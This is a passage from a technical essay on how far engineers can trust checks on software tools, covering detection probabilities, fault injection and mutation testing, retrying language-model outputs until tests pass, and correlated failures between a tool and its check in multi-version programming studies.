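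They also look for errors differently. For each use, the analyst goes through six types: errors in reading the input, errors in processing it, wrong configuration, problems in the operating environment, misunderstandings by the user, and slips in handling the tool. Their main example is a spreadsheet for managing test data. Someone might start from an outdated template or type a number into the wrong cell. A computer's language settings might change how the spreadsheet shows decimal points. Hillebrand and colleagues acknowledge that users' mistakes don't strictly belong in an analysis of tool errors, but they include them so that the checks cover the whole interaction. Reactive Systems also covers outside faults and misuse in the analysis of its testing tool.

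The six types help analysts remember causes they might otherwise forget. But the example table gives each type only one line, so one grade may have to cover several quite different problems. Hillebrand and colleagues suggest splitting these lines for a rigorous analysis.

### How far the grades can be trusted

Wildmoser and colleagues argue that both of their strategies can find every potential error, because each one must have a cause inside the tool and an effect on some output. This is true in principle, but an analyst on a deadline may not think of them all. They acknowledge that completeness can hardly be measured, since nobody knows how many errors a tool has. They propose a more modest test, in which analysts list potential errors before seeing the errors already found in the tool, then count how many of those their list covers. A vendor's bug list would be an obvious source of known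 errors. They left this measurement to future work in 2012.

Hillebrand and colleagues relied on expert judgement to grade the checks, asking the people most familiar with each one to estimate its detection probability conservatively as high, medium or low. In the spreadsheet example, detection of a bug that calculates wrong cell values gets a "high" because somebody reviews the output files. But a reviewer reading a table of plausible numbers won't notice a wrong one unless they recalculate it. Wildmoser's tutorial gives TD1 to the inspection of the compiler log, which also depends on a person staying alert through a dull task. An automatic comparison with an approved list of options would be easier to defend.

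Other engineers trust reviews less. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for automotive software, uses a simpler form in which the analyst states whether detection is "sufficient". The sample entry in its *Tool Verification Report Template* covers a tool that might generate a wrong requirement or leave one out, and it rates reviews as insufficient. The two ratings don't contradict each other, because they apply to different uses, but an assessor can learn very little from the word "review" alone on a form.

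An evaluation can also confuse the chance that a tool goes wrong with the chance that somebody notices. Eclipse S-CORE's *symbol report and blanket*, a draft evaluation of two programs that process coverage data, considers the case in which they report a function as covered when it isn't. The safety measures it lists include the wide use of the tool and the tests that developers run on each new release. These are reasons to expect fewer errors and would be useful evidence for qualification, but they don't support a claim of detection because they wouldn't help a project notice a wrong coverage figure in its own results.

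None of these studies measured whether two analysts would assign the same grades. Wildmoser and colleagues planned to have people with different backgrounds apply the strategies and compare the results, but they hadn't done so when they published. In the 37-tool study, the developers' review gives some protection against what a single analyst might miss, but it doesn't test agreement because the developers were correcting an existing model. If two teams separately graded the same ten tools, their disagreements would show how much a grade depends on who assigned it.

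The rule that an error takes the grade of its best check doesn't count any benefit from combining checks. Suppose two checks each catch 80% of the cases of an error. If their misses are independent, together they catch 96%, since only 20% of 20% get past both. If they miss the same cases, they still catch only 80%. Adding a second check can't reduce the share of cases caught, so the rule is cautious, provided the best check's grade is right.

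Conrad, Munier and Rauch, in *Qualifying Software Tools According to ISO 26262*, grade the combination of checks instead. They describe a workflow of reviews, tests and other checks around a MathWorks code generator, and assign TD1 to the full workflow and TD2 to a suitable part of it. This is closer to how engineers think about layers of checks, but a single grade for the whole workflow doesn't show which check would catch which error. The paper isn't an independent evaluation, because Conrad and Munier worked for MathWorks and Rauch worked for TÜV SÜD, which assessed the approach. Hillebrand and colleagues object that such workflows tie the user to one vendor and its partners, and that they largely shift the task of detecting errors to particular verification tools.

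Neither approach accounts for the number of errors that might occur. If twenty errors occurred over the life of a project, each with an independent 95% chance of detection, the chance of catching all of them would be about 36%. An assessor who accepts 95% as "high" would give the use TD1 whether the project is likely to have one such error or twenty.

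## How much a passed check shows

A passed check makes an output less likely to be wrong. ISO 26262 describes the reduction only as "high" or "medium", but engineers can calculate it from three numbers: the chance *p* that an output contains an error before anyone checks it, the check's detection probability *d*, and its false-alarm rate *a*, which is the chance that it flags a correct output.

### The error that remains after a pass

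A wrong output passes if the check misses the error, so the chance of a wrong pass is p(1 − d). A correct output passes if it causes no false alarm, so the chance of a correct pass is (1 − p)(1 − a). Dividing the wrong passes by all the passes gives the chance that a passed output is wrong:

P(error given a pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

Suppose a code generator gets 2% of its files wrong and the check never raises a false alarm. Of 10,000 files, 200 are wrong. If the check catches 90% of the wrong files, 20 of them pass along with the 9,800 correct files, so about 0.2% of the passed files are wrong. If it catches only 50%, 100 wrong files pass, and about 1% of the passed files are wrong.

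Suppose the 90% check also flags 5% of the correct files. The remaining error hardly changes, but the engineers now have 670 flagged files to look at, of which 490 are correct. A high false-alarm rate can also make a detection probability meaningless. A program that flags half of all files at random has a detection probability of 50%, but 2% of the files it passes are wrong, the same share as before the check.

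The result depends on p as much as on d. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) imagine 10,000 programs, of which only 200 have no faults, and a series of tests that 5% of the faulty programs would pass. About 490 faulty programs pass along with the 200 good ones, so a program that passes has only a 29% chance of being free of faults, though an engineer might claim "95% confidence" in it. They add that this confidence level would be the same whether the program was written by "notorious incompetents" or by the best company in the field.

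A pass multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − d)/(1 − a), so users of a compiler can work out how much it lowers those odds even though they rarely know p. With d at 90% and no false alarms, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. If several checks miss errors independently, their factors multiply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses similar reasoning to work out how many passed checks a person needs before accepting a claim from a language model. It also requires a limit on how often the person carries out the check wrongly, which is harder to establish than the power of the check. If a comparison catches 99% of errors when people do it properly, and they do so 90% of the time, d may be only about 89%.

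### Averages hide kinds of error

Suppose 95 of every 100 errors that Zip makes are corrupted files, which the Diff comparison always catches, and the other five are the wrong-format archives, which it always misses. The average detection probability is 95%, but neither kind of error is caught 95% of the time. If a later version of Zip made the two kinds equally often, the average would drop to 50% even though the check hadn't changed.

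The team therefore has to estimate the detection probability d for each kind of error and add up what remains, p(1 − d), across all kinds. If d is zero for one kind, the total can't be lower than that kind's p, however well the check catches the rest.

A pass rule can hide an error in the same way. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a set of automatic checks for software that coding agents rebuild from old programs and specifications. Three of the criteria gave full marks for passing at least 90% of the cases. Passing 12 of 13 circuit designs was therefore enough, and the checks accepted a circuit description that had a proven counterexample. The developers found 28 defects in their own checks. Most wrongly denied the agents credit, and only two let bad work through. In all but one case, the developers had at first blamed the model.

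### What a test set can detect

How likely a statistical test is to detect a fault depends on the amount of data. Suppose an image classifier normally gets 95% of images right, and a fault in the training framework lowers this to 94%. The team knows the normal figure from long experience and runs a one-sided test at the 5% level. The test raises an alarm only if the result is so low that a healthy classifier would score that low or lower at most 5% of the time.

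With 500 test images, a healthy classifier gets about 25 wrong and the faulty one about 30. Chance often moves either number by five, so the test detects the fault only about 28% of the time by the usual normal approximation, or about 25% by an exact calculation. With 10,000 images, the expected numbers are 500 and 600, and chance typically moves them by less than 25, so the test detects the fault more than 99% of the time.

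| Test images | Expected wrong answers, healthy and faulty | Chance of noticing the drop to 94% | Chance that the set contains an input that occurs once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 and 30 | 28% | 5% |
| 3,100 | 155 and 186 | 80% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 500 and 600 | over 99% | 63% |

Statisticians call the chance of noticing a real difference the *power* of a test, which here equals d. If 2% of training runs have this fault, a pass on 500 images lowers the chance that the classifier is faulty only to about 1.5%, while a pass on 10,000 images lowers it to less than 0.01%.

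The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives 80% as a common target for power. Reaching it in this example takes about 3,100 images. The textbook also warns that detecting small effects takes very large samples. Detecting a drop of a tenth of a percentage point would take about 300,000 images at the same target.

A team that can't get more images could use a looser significance level. *Comparative Separation* (2026), a study of fairness tests for classifiers, notes that this increases power but also false alarms. With 500 images and a 20% level, the test would detect the drop about 57% of the time, but it would also flag one in five healthy classifiers.

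Comparing the classifier with a trusted one on the same images can also help detect a fault. The standard method, McNemar's test, counts only the images that exactly one of them gets right. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that, for a given difference in accuracy, the test has more power when the two models agree on more items. Suppose the faulty classifier differs from the trusted one only by getting an extra 1% of the images wrong. With 500 images, the paired test detects this about 56% of the time, twice as often as a test of the faulty classifier's accuracy against the known 95%. But two training runs often differ for harmless reasons. If the faulty classifier gets 4% of the images wrong that the trusted one gets right, and another 3% right that the trusted one gets wrong, the net loss is still 1%, but the chance of detecting it falls to about 20%.

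None of this helps much with rare errors. Suppose a tool error makes the classifier fail on one input in 10,000, perhaps on a road sign in unusual light. A random set of 500 images has a 95% chance of containing no such input. Even if it contains one, the error adds only one wrong answer, too few for a test of overall accuracy to detect. A fleet of cars that classified a million images would encounter the problem about a hundred times. Engineers disagree about how well larger test sets solve the problem of faulty training tools, but a random set would need about 30,000 images to have a 95% chance of including even one such input. To detect an error like this, somebody has to suspect that unusual light causes failures and collect images of signs in that light.

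### Estimating detection by planting faults

To estimate d, a team needs wrong outputs and a record of which ones the check flagged. Language models make enough mistakes in ordinary use to provide the wrong outputs. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) collects a pilot sample of answers to each task, typically 8 to 64, labels each one correct or incorrect, and counts how often the check accepts the correct answers and how often it accepts the incorrect ones. A compiler may go years without a known error in a particular project, so its users have to create errors deliberately.

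*Fault injection* means planting errors on purpose to see whether a check catches them. To test the Diff comparison this way, a release engineer could damage some bytes in a packed file, leave a file out or change a permission, then run the comparison as usual. If people do the checking, they shouldn't know which outputs contain planted errors, because they will look harder at those.

*Mutation testing* automates this for program code. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" turned into "less than or equal". The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the share of mutants they detect is the *mutation score*. Mutating the output of a code generator is an easy way to imitate some of the mistakes the generator could make.

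If a team plants 300 faults and the check catches them all, its miss rate could still be above zero. With a miss rate of *m*, the chance of no misses in 300 independent trials is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is just under 1%. So 1% is an upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence. Three misses in 300 would raise the bound to about 2.6%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same calculation to surgeons who haven't yet seen a certain complication. When there are more than 30 cases and no complications, they approximate the bound by dividing three by the number of cases.

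The bound applies only to the mixture of faults that the team planted. If the 300 faults were 30 each of ten kinds, the bound for any one kind would be about 10%. The team would need to plant about 3,000 faults to show a miss rate below 1% for every kind.

People also misuse these bounds in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several of them makes the result increasingly pessimistic, because the true rates are unlikely to all be at their upper limits at once. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all available knowledge and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Some excess caution may be acceptable in a safety argument, but it can mislead a team comparing two checks. A check with 30 clean trials will look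 ten times worse than one with 300, even if the two are equally good.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

The calculation from 300 planted faults assumes that the check would catch real errors as often as planted ones. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly for mutants and ordinary programming mistakes. In a study of a small number of programs, Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants were similar to real faults, but faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect.

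Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, ran a much larger study, with 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took the developers' tests from before it was discovered, added the test that exposed it, and checked whether the improved tests caught at least one more mutant. If they did, the mutants represented that fault, in the sense that trying to catch them could have led someone to write the missing test.

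The new test caught additional mutants for 73% of the faults. Some of the other 27% were simple, such as a call that searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and better mutation tools could imitate them. But 63 of the 357 faults had no obvious counterpart among small changes to the code.

The true share may well be higher. Just and colleagues had to discard any fault that no existing test could reproduce, and such faults are probably among the hardest to detect.

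Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, object that the earlier study did not account for the number of tests. A larger set of tests catches more mutants and more real faults, so the two counts will rise together even if they are otherwise barely related. Using C as well as Java programs, they found only a weak correlation between mutation score and real fault detection among sets of tests of the same size. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, and the rest mostly added noise. Yet the sets of tests with the highest scores did catch significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size. Mutants therefore seem to be a good guide to where tests need improving, but a mutation score of 90% doesn't justify claiming that d is 90%.

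The mutation score depends on which mutants are counted. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), the same tests score 26.09% if the total includes mutants in code that no test runs, and 41.38% if it leaves them out. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them. Counting them makes the tests look worse than they are, but no general method can identify them all.

Bertolino and Strigini thought small planted changes might represent the real faults in a short procedure, but doubted this for large, mature systems, where many failures come from mismatches between modules or from faults that mask one another. The problem is worse for very good software because nobody has seen the faults that remain, so nobody knows what kind to plant. This is probably true of a mature compiler.

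A passed check shows less if some of the tool's real errors are unlike the planted faults. As a rough example, suppose a check caught all 300 planted faults, but 27% of the tool's real errors are unlike anything the team planted. In the worst case, the check misses all of those and 1% of the rest. The team could then claim only that d, the share of real errors the check catches, is at least 72%, rather than 99%. The 27% comes from mistakes in Java libraries, and the figure for compilers or training frameworks might be quite different. A team can strengthen its case by planting errors from the tool's own bug list, since these have actually occurred.

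### Retrying until the check passes

People often respond to a failed check by running the tool again. This rarely changes a compiler's output, but a language model usually gives a different answer each time, and many systems rerun the model until an answer passes the tests. If the check passes 5% of wrong outputs, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least one of 20 independent wrong attempts.

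The attempts may also include correct answers. Iyengar gives an exact formula for independent attempts at one task. If *s* is the chance that an attempt passes and *r* is the share of passes that are correct, the chance of accepting a correct answer within N attempts is r[1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]. Suppose a model solves a task 10% of the time, and the check passes all its correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Then s is 14.5% and r is 69%. A single attempt gives an accepted correct answer 10% of the time and an accepted wrong one 4.5% of the time. With up to 20 attempts, these figures rise to 66% and 30%, and further attempts can't raise the chance of a correct answer above 69%.

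For a single task, the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays at 31% however many attempts the model gets, but across many tasks the share rises with more attempts. For example, if the model solves half the tasks 90% of the time and can't solve the other half, about 6% of accepted answers are wrong after one attempt per task, and about 39% after up to 20. The share rises because the easy tasks pass early, so nearly all the later attempts are at tasks the model can't solve.

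Real tasks vary a lot in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves an average problem in a set of 128 maths problems 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which used 10,000 attempts per maths problem, also found many problems where correct answers were rare.

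Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry short programming tasks until their code passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran the accepted code on a much more thorough set. The weaker models' accepted programs failed the thorough tests more often. Even with unlimited retries, some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by a stronger model. When a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. If the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the weaker model at all.

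The models Stroebl and colleagues used are now old, but the argument applies to any check that sometimes passes wrong outputs. They note that the problem doesn't arise with a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof, since a failed attempt then wastes only time.

Iyengar found that checks on three sets of programming tasks accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from more capable models. A stronger model's accepted answers can still be more likely to be correct, because it makes fewer errors. Suppose a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and the check misses 5% of its errors, while a strong model is wrong 10% of the time and the check misses 15%. If the check accepts every correct answer, about 31% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 1.6% of the strong model's. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same dependence on the model's ability for maths solutions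 that pass an automatic check and then become training data.

Retries also make a faulty tool more likely to pass an ordinary statistical test. The faulty classifier from the earlier example has a 72% chance of passing the test on 500 images. If the team trains it again with the same faulty framework, tests it on 500 new images and keeps whichever version passes, the chance of a pass rises to 92%. A release record should therefore give the number of attempts and the final result. Keeping some tests out of the retry loop and running them once on the accepted output also helps, although they add little if they miss the same cases as the tests inside the loop.

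### When an estimate expires

An estimate of d describes a particular check on the errors of a particular tool in a particular use. If any of these changes, the estimate may no longer apply.

A new version of the tool may make new kinds of error. It can also lower d by fixing old ones. Bertolino and Strigini explain that debugging tends to remove the easily detected faults first, so the faults that remain are harder to find. Suppose a tool makes 90 errors a year that a check catches 99% of the time and ten that it catches 20% of the time. The average d is about 91%. If the vendor fixes most of the faults behind the easily caught errors, so that only ten of those errors remain a year, the average drops to about 60%. The number of missed errors falls slightly, from about nine a year to eight, but 91% is no longer the right figure for users' calculations.

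A fix can also introduce a new fault. Bertolino and Strigini therefore assume, for highly critical software, that testing restarts from scratch after any change, so only tests run since then count towards release. Doing the same for tools would be a lot of work for a team that gets a new compiler every month. It would be less work to read the list of changes, plant faults of any new kind and repeat a sample of the old ones.

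People may change a check without treating it as a change. They may loosen a threshold to get rid of false alarms, or start skimming a listing they used to read carefully. A check can also become weaker when the tool is used differently. If the team planted its 300 faults in small archives, the result doesn't cover a 5-gigabyte archive, where Zip may fail in ways the planted faults didn't imitate. If the tool is put in an automatic retry loop, the check may still catch 95% of individual wrong outputs, but the loop can keep submitting new ones until one passes.

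## When the tool and the check fail on the same cases

A check can miss a much larger share of a tool's real errors than of errors planted at random, because the cases the tool gets wrong may also be hard for the check. For example, a compiler is most likely to mistranslate unusual code, and the people who write the tests may not think to include such code. If so, multiplying the tool's error rate by the check's miss rate on planted errors gives far too low an estimate of how often errors go undetected.

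### What independence means

Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A), so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Knight and Leveson use this definition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) to test whether separately written programs fail independently. For a tool and its check, A is the event that the tool gets a case wrong, and B is the event that the check would miss an error in that case. The events are independent if the check is as likely to miss an error in the cases the tool gets wrong as it would be in any other case.

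People also call two programs "independent" when different teams wrote them, when they come from different vendors, or when they have no code in common. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish diversity in the development process, in the finished programs and in how the programs fail. Separate teams usually write different code, and different code often fails on different inputs, but neither is guaranteed. Two compilers from rival companies might share no code and still mishandle the same rare construct because both teams misread the same paragraph of the C standard.

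Different code is neither sufficient nor necessary for different failures, and even copies of the same program can fail at different times. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The arrangement tolerated 82% of software-caused failures, because many of them depended on a precise internal state that didn't occur on both machines.

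### What a tool and its check can share

A *common-cause failure* occurs when a tool and its check go wrong on the same case because of something they share. There are many possibilities:

- Two compilers may contain the same bought-in parser. If it misreads a formula, both will compile the same wrong formula.
- A code generator and the simulator that checks it may call the same maths library and get the same wrong value for a sine. Two frameworks for training models can share a library in the same way.
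- Both programs may follow the same specification. If it defines rounding wrongly, their results will match.
- They may read the same input data, as Zip and Diff do when somebody leaves a stale file in the original tree.
- They may run on the same hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.
- Their developers may have misunderstood the problem in the same way, for example at boundary conditions, where programmers often slip.

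A team can ask vendors which parser they use and choose a compiler with a different one. Shared misunderstandings are harder to find because they don't appear on any list of components. Keeping the developers apart may not prevent them and can have drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

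### Hard cases and the covariance term

Even if a tool and its check share no components and their developers never talk, the two can fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined a population of programmers, each writing a program to the same specification. For each input *x*, let θ(x) be the proportion of these programs that would fail on it, which measures how hard the input is.

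If two programs come from this population at random, the chance that both fail on a given input is θ(x)². For that input, their failures are independent. But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

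P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is that square plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. When difficulty varies, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

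Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own measure of difficulty, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x). The chance of a joint failure becomes:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

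The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. This version fits a tool and its check better, since they usually do different jobs. Here θ_A(x) is the chance that the tool gets case x wrong, and θ_B(x) is the chance that the check would miss an error in it.

Suppose 10% of source files are hard. The compiler gets 10% of the hard files and 0.1% of the easy ones wrong, and the check would miss an error at the same rates. Each then fails on 1.09% of files overall (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1%). If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0109² of the files, or about 119 in a million. They actually both fail on 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.001², or about 1,001 in a million, more than eight times as many. The difference of 882 in a million is the covariance.

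The result changes if some of the files that are hard for the compiler are easy for the check, even with the same failure rates:

| Share of the compiler's hard files that are also hard for the check | Wrong outputs that pass, per million files |
|---|---|
| All | 1,001 |
| Half | 511 |
| One in ten | 119 |
| None | 21 |

The failures are exactly independent in the third row, where a file that is hard for the compiler is no more likely than any other to be hard for the check. If no file is hard for both, the check works better than it would if the failures were independent.

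This also affects estimates of the detection probability made by planting errors. If a team plants errors in files chosen at random, the check will miss 1.09% of them, so its detection probability will appear to be 98.9%. But the compiler makes most of its errors in hard files. If the same files are hard for both the compiler and the check, the check misses 1,001 of the compiler's 10,900 errors per million files, so it detects only about 91% of real errors. The team would get a better estimate by planting errors mainly in files similar to those the compiler has got wrong before.

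Few teams could work out the covariance for their own tools, because measuring θ(x) directly would take many separately developed programs and most projects have one tool and one check. Littlewood and colleagues therefore use the models to caution against assuming independence and to give general guidance in favour of different methods, but not to calculate the reliability of a particular pair. They also see no current way to justify claiming negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from an experiment with planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

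The models do show how much assuming independence could mislead a project. Eckhardt and Lee considered systems that run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. They used a hypothetical but plausible distribution of difficulty in which an average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. With the assumed variation in difficulty, it would take 17 versions. Adding versions also makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote on any input that more than half of all programs would fail on.

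### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system, a program that had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other. They received 15 sets of test data with the expected results, and each finished program had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. The tests differed between programs so that a common set wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

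The result was 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from California. Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a "gold" program, which had already been run on several million tests. They counted a failure if a program crashed or got any of a test's 241 output values wrong. They would have missed a fault shared by the gold program and all the others, but such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion.

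Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 tests on which two or more failed. There were 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of them. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

Some of the pairs would have made very poor checks for each other. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests. Program 20, from California, failed only 936 of the million tests, so if the two failed independently, it would be expected to fail less than one of those 323. It failed all of them. Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27, with 9,656 failures, but it failed only 36 of the 323. It would therefore have been a much better check on program 8 than program 20, despite having about ten times as many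 failures overall. Eight of the 18 Californian programs failed none of the 323.

This slightly overstates the problem, because two programs that fail the same test don't necessarily give the same wrong values. Comparing all 241 values might still reveal a difference, but comparing only the final launch decisions couldn't, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same.

About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis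 and geometry, not to the specification.

### Criticisms of the experiment

An obvious objection is that the programmers were students, and 21 of them had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson answered that the students were about to enter the profession at a high level, and that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the common mistakes. They responded to the suggestion that the students were too alike by saying that the students' education and experience varied considerably. All the common faults in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

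The programs' small size is a more serious limitation. They had between 327 and 1,004 lines, while real systems can have millions, and many faults in large systems occur where components connect. Knight and Leveson accepted that their results apply only to small programs, but pointed out that few projects could afford to duplicate more than their most critical functions. They also defended the amount of testing, because each test represented an unusual event on the radar, and a million such events would take about twenty years if one occurred every ten minutes.

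In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some supporters of multi-version programming had made inaccurate statements about their work. Their original claim was narrower than many later accounts of it. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently for the one problem they studied, and said that the result might not extend to other problems and didn't mean that multi-version programming never works.

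The experiment also showed a large benefit from majority voting. Knight and Leveson calculated how every possible group of three programs would have performed, and the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably worse than some single programs. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment with professional programmers in which adding a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. A check that catches 70% of errors is useful, even though most assessors would probably not accept it as a "high degree of confidence".

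### Comparing programs without assuming independence

Disagreements between programs can reveal many errors even if the programs often fail together. In *differential testing*, engineers feed the same inputs to several programs that should give the same results, then investigate any differences. To test compilers, they can generate random source programs, compile each one with different compilers, run the compiled versions and compare the outputs. They don't need to know the right answers, so they can run far more tests than they could check by hand.

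In the earlier example, suppose the check is a second compiler and the same programs are hard for both. Out of a million random programs, exactly one compiler will be wrong on about 19,800, and each of these will show up as a difference in output. Both will be wrong on about 1,000, and some of these may also show up because the wrong outputs differ. Comparing the compilers would be an excellent way to find bugs, even though their failures are far from independent.

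Fixing a bug can also expose errors that the programs previously shared. Two of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had the fault with the 180-degree angle. It made one program fail 231 tests and the other fail 37 of the same tests. Comparing the two would have revealed a difference on the other 194. Once the developers had fixed the first program, comparing them again would have revealed the second program's 37 failures.

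A release engineer who compares the outputs of two compilers on a single product doesn't have this advantage. If both compilers mistranslate some of the product's code in the same way, the comparison will pass, even if one of them also mistranslates other programs in ways the other doesn't. A long list of bugs found by differential testing is good evidence that the testing is worth doing, but it doesn't show how many errors the compilers share. Knight and Leveson noted that researchers in two earlier experiments had assumed an output was correct whenever both versions agreed, and so might have overlooked common errors.

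Repeated comparison may make two compilers less useful as checks on each other. Each round of testing and fixing removes faults that make them disagree but leaves faults that affect both in exactly the same way. The compilers will make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be common to both. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off between the reliability of each version and the diversity of the versions.

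Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made code much cheaper. Cheaper code makes it easier to find disagreements between versions, but it doesn't make their failures independent, particularly if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

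Teams that want to rely on two fallible programs have to measure how often they fail together. This is practical when failures are fairly common, but becomes impossible for very reliable programs. A team would have to see about three million representative cases without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below one in a million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming programs fail independently at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

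### A check that may be perfect

One can multiply two probabilities without assuming that the failures are independent, but only if the check is very simple. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed the argument from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station has a primary system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired secondary system, and either can shut down the reactor. Someone might plausibly claim that the secondary system has no faults, but not that the primary system has none.

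The same reasoning can apply to a complicated tool and a simple check. Let p_A be the chance that the tool gets a case wrong, and let p_B be the chance that the check is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one wrong output it would pass. The argument has three steps:

1. If the check is perfect, no wrong output gets past it.
2. If the check is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it misses every error the tool makes.
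3. Whether the check is perfect doesn't vary from case to case. If p_A and p_B are known, then seeing the tool fail on a particular case doesn't change the chance that the check is imperfect.

The chance that a wrong output passes is therefore at most p_A × p_B. If a code generator gets one file in 1,000 wrong and there is a 1% chance that its check is imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. Hard cases don't invalidate this calculation because the second step already assumes that an imperfect check fails whenever the tool does.

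The bound is an average over what the team doesn't know, so the error rate on any one project may not be close to it. In this example, there is a 99% chance that the check never passes a wrong file and a 1% chance that it passes some. In the worst case, one file in every 1,000 will be wrong for as long as the team uses the check. Running the same check on more files doesn't average this out.

Good evidence for p_B is hard to get. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a formal specification that engineers have good reason to trust, a proof that the software meets it, and tests with no failures. A proof alone isn't enough because the specification might be wrong. If a test or an analysis reveals a fault, the software can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say the whole channel must then be replaced. A check with a long record of catching 99% of errors doesn't qualify either,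 because it is known to miss some.

The third step also assumes that the probabilities are known, but assessors can only estimate them. An assessor who sees the tool fail might wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements, and then whether the check's developers did too. To account for this, Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for the chance of a problem common to both, which gives a bound of about C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, in line with the limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for such claims. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to this uncertainty in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, using a model of a "quasi-perfect" channel.

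With C at 1 in 100,000, the bound for the code generator doubles to 2 in 100,000. Cutting the chance that the check is imperfect from 1% to 0.1% would lower the bound only to 1.1 in 100,000. Further work on the check would then hardly help, and the team would do better to look for mistakes in whatever the generator and the check have in common.

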